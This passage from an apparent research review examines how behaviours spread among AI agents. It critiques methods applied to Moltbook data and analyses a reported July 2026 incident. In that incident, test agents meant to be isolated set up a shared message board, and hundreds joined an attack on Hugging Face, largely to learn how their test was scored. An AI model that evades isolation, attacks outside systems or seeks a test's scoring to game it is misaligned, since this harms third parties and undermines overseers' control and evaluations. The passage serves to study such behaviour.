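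In a second analysis, Yee and Koh examined how soon agents adopted a phrase. Each further exposure was associated with a 47 percent lower rate of adoption at any given moment. After five exposures, the rate would be about 4 percent of its starting value, whereas the first equation makes adoption more likely after five exposures than after none. Selection could explain part of this contradiction, because the most receptive agents adopt early, and those that have seen a phrase many times without using it are disproportionately agents that would never have adopted it. Yee and Koh suggest that familiarity may suppress adoption, but their data can't separate this effect from selection.

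The larger problem is that the method traces behaviour through shared phrases, which agents can also produce independently. Suppose a two-word phrase has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any post. It will appear in about 100 of 100,000 posts without any copying, and the method will count the first as the origin and the rest as further uses. Agents on the same base model tend to choose the same words, which makes such matches more likely. Yee and Koh could not allow for this because the records do not include each agent's model.

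They also found that a few cascades were enormous and most were small, but the frequencies of ordinary phrases have a similar distribution. Searching for exact phrases also misses agents that adopt an idea in their own words. It would be useful to run the same analysis on agents that could not have read one another, to see how many "cascades" the method finds when nothing has spread.

### People behind the agents

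The first agent to show a new behaviour may have got it from a person. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced six phenomena that attracted wide attention in Moltbook's first two weeks, including claims of consciousness and a new religion. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one was suggested by the platform's design, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

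Li's main test is based on how regularly an agent posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it will make them less regular. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their average. Of 9,838 agents, 15 percent scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 55 percent scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced.

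The first figure is probably too low. The software wakes an agent at regular intervals, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts with probability p on each visit, the expected result is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts on fewer than three quarters of its visits falls outside the autonomous group even if no human intervenes.

The second may be too high because the site was offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent with 20 posts, exactly four hours apart except for one gap of 44 hours, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation leaves out the gap. This also weakens Li's check on the method. Li found that 88 percent of the authors who returned in the first six hours had irregular rhythms, but any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has such a gap in its record.

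Evidence other than rhythm also points to human involvement. People could post directly as any agent whose access key they held, and four accounts produced about a third of all comments. An owner who keeps prompting a behaviour affects the adoption curve like an innovator outside the population, and can introduce the behaviour in many places at once.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the computer-security skills of tens of thousands of agents. It intended to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave one another messages on a shared board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI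 platform Hugging Face. About 95 percent ran on one internal research model.

Unlike Moltbook's public data, this record includes transcripts of what agents read, did and reasoned. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had learned the real time. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes. Errors could reach several hours where an agent had seldom learned the time. Researchers can therefore reconstruct the order in which most agents adopted a behaviour, though not always for agents that acted within minutes of one another.

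Use of the board spread quickly at first. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted on it, and after six hours 76 had. Later growth came both from existing agents discovering the board and from new agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

Several practices had more than one origin. An agent founded the main board about five hours after another board had been created, apparently without knowing of it. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent introduced mailboxes again, and Wijk and colleagues believe it had not seen the earlier one. They found the first clear case of copying roughly eight hours after that, when an agent inspected a mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would use this new convention. A researcher who had only the messages would probably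 have traced all mailboxes to the first one.

An agent's own account of how a behaviour started can be wrong. The founder of the main board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but Wijk and colleagues think the founder's messages had inspired the others.

### Copying or a shared goal?

On 11 July, after an agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The board had 533 active agents at the time. Under Axelrod's rule with five features, one innovator adds at most 0.8 adopters per unit of time on average, so a rise of 70 percentage points among 533 agents would take at least 466 units, or about 466 chances to change per agent. But agents that arrived during the attack joined very soon after finding the board, so they were not copying in this way.

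A shared goal explains part of the speed. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they wanted to know how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the apparent reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scoring, while only 25 were following an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check these labels in detail.

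But the goal alone does not explain why so many agents chose the same target on the same morning. The agents shared the goal before they made contact, but they learned of this way to pursue it from one another, through posts on the board that named the target, reported success and asked for help. Sharing a model may have helped, since agents often understood very terse messages at once. Influence, similarity and common cause all contributed, but we can't tell from the record how much each did.

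Agents in the same test that never found the board could show how often the same model chose the target without contact. The main set of transcripts leaves them out, because OpenAI selected it by searching for use of the board. OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers, so a new experiment with it is no longer possible in practice.

### The closest thing to an adoption curve

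One small episode on the board does give a dated sequence of adopters. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, an agent began to sign its messages cryptographically, which lets others check who wrote them. Each agent had to publish a key before it could sign. Wijk and colleagues list the time at which each of 19 keys appeared. Their list gives the following curve when the first agent is left out.

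| Minutes after the first key | Other agents that had published a key |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5 |
| 60 | 7 |
| 90 | 13 |
| 120 | 16 |
| 150 | 18 |
| End of the day | 18 |

The number of adopters rises fairly steadily for more than two hours and then stops. With only 18 adopters, a straight line that ends abruptly fits the data about as well as a weak S-curve. The speed alone does not exclude Axelrod's rule either. Under this rule, with five features, 18 adopters would take at least 22.5 units of time on average, so each agent would need a chance to change about every six minutes.

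The curve is still not directly comparable with the model's. Published keys stay on the board, so the count can't fall when an agent stops signing, and three of the 19 agents signed only one message. The impersonation gave every agent a reason to sign, so some may have started without copying others. Some agents checked the first signatures, and at least one began signing after seeing them, but the published account doesn't establish what most agents had read. It also doesn't give the number of agents active during those hours, so the share that adopted signing is unknown.

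A researcher with access to the transcripts could fill several of these gaps. They could find every agent that had read a signed message, record whether it then signed its own, and measure time in messages read instead of minutes. This would give a response curve as well as an adoption curve, but both would come from a single run.

Moltbook's public data cannot support the same analysis. According to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), the existing collections contain posts, comments, labels, agents' activity over time or networks of interactions. A comparable record would also need:

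- each agent's base model, instructions and owner
- everything the agent read, with the time
- each occasion on which it could have used the behaviour, and whether it did
- the times at which agents started and stopped running
- any change to shared instructions or software.

Even with all this, Moltbook could not show what would have happened without the first adopter. That would take repeated runs of the same population. In half of them, the experimenter would commit one agent to an arbitrary new label, and in the other half to an old one. The runs with the old label would measure independent invention, and the difference between the two average adoption curves would show what one innovator adds.
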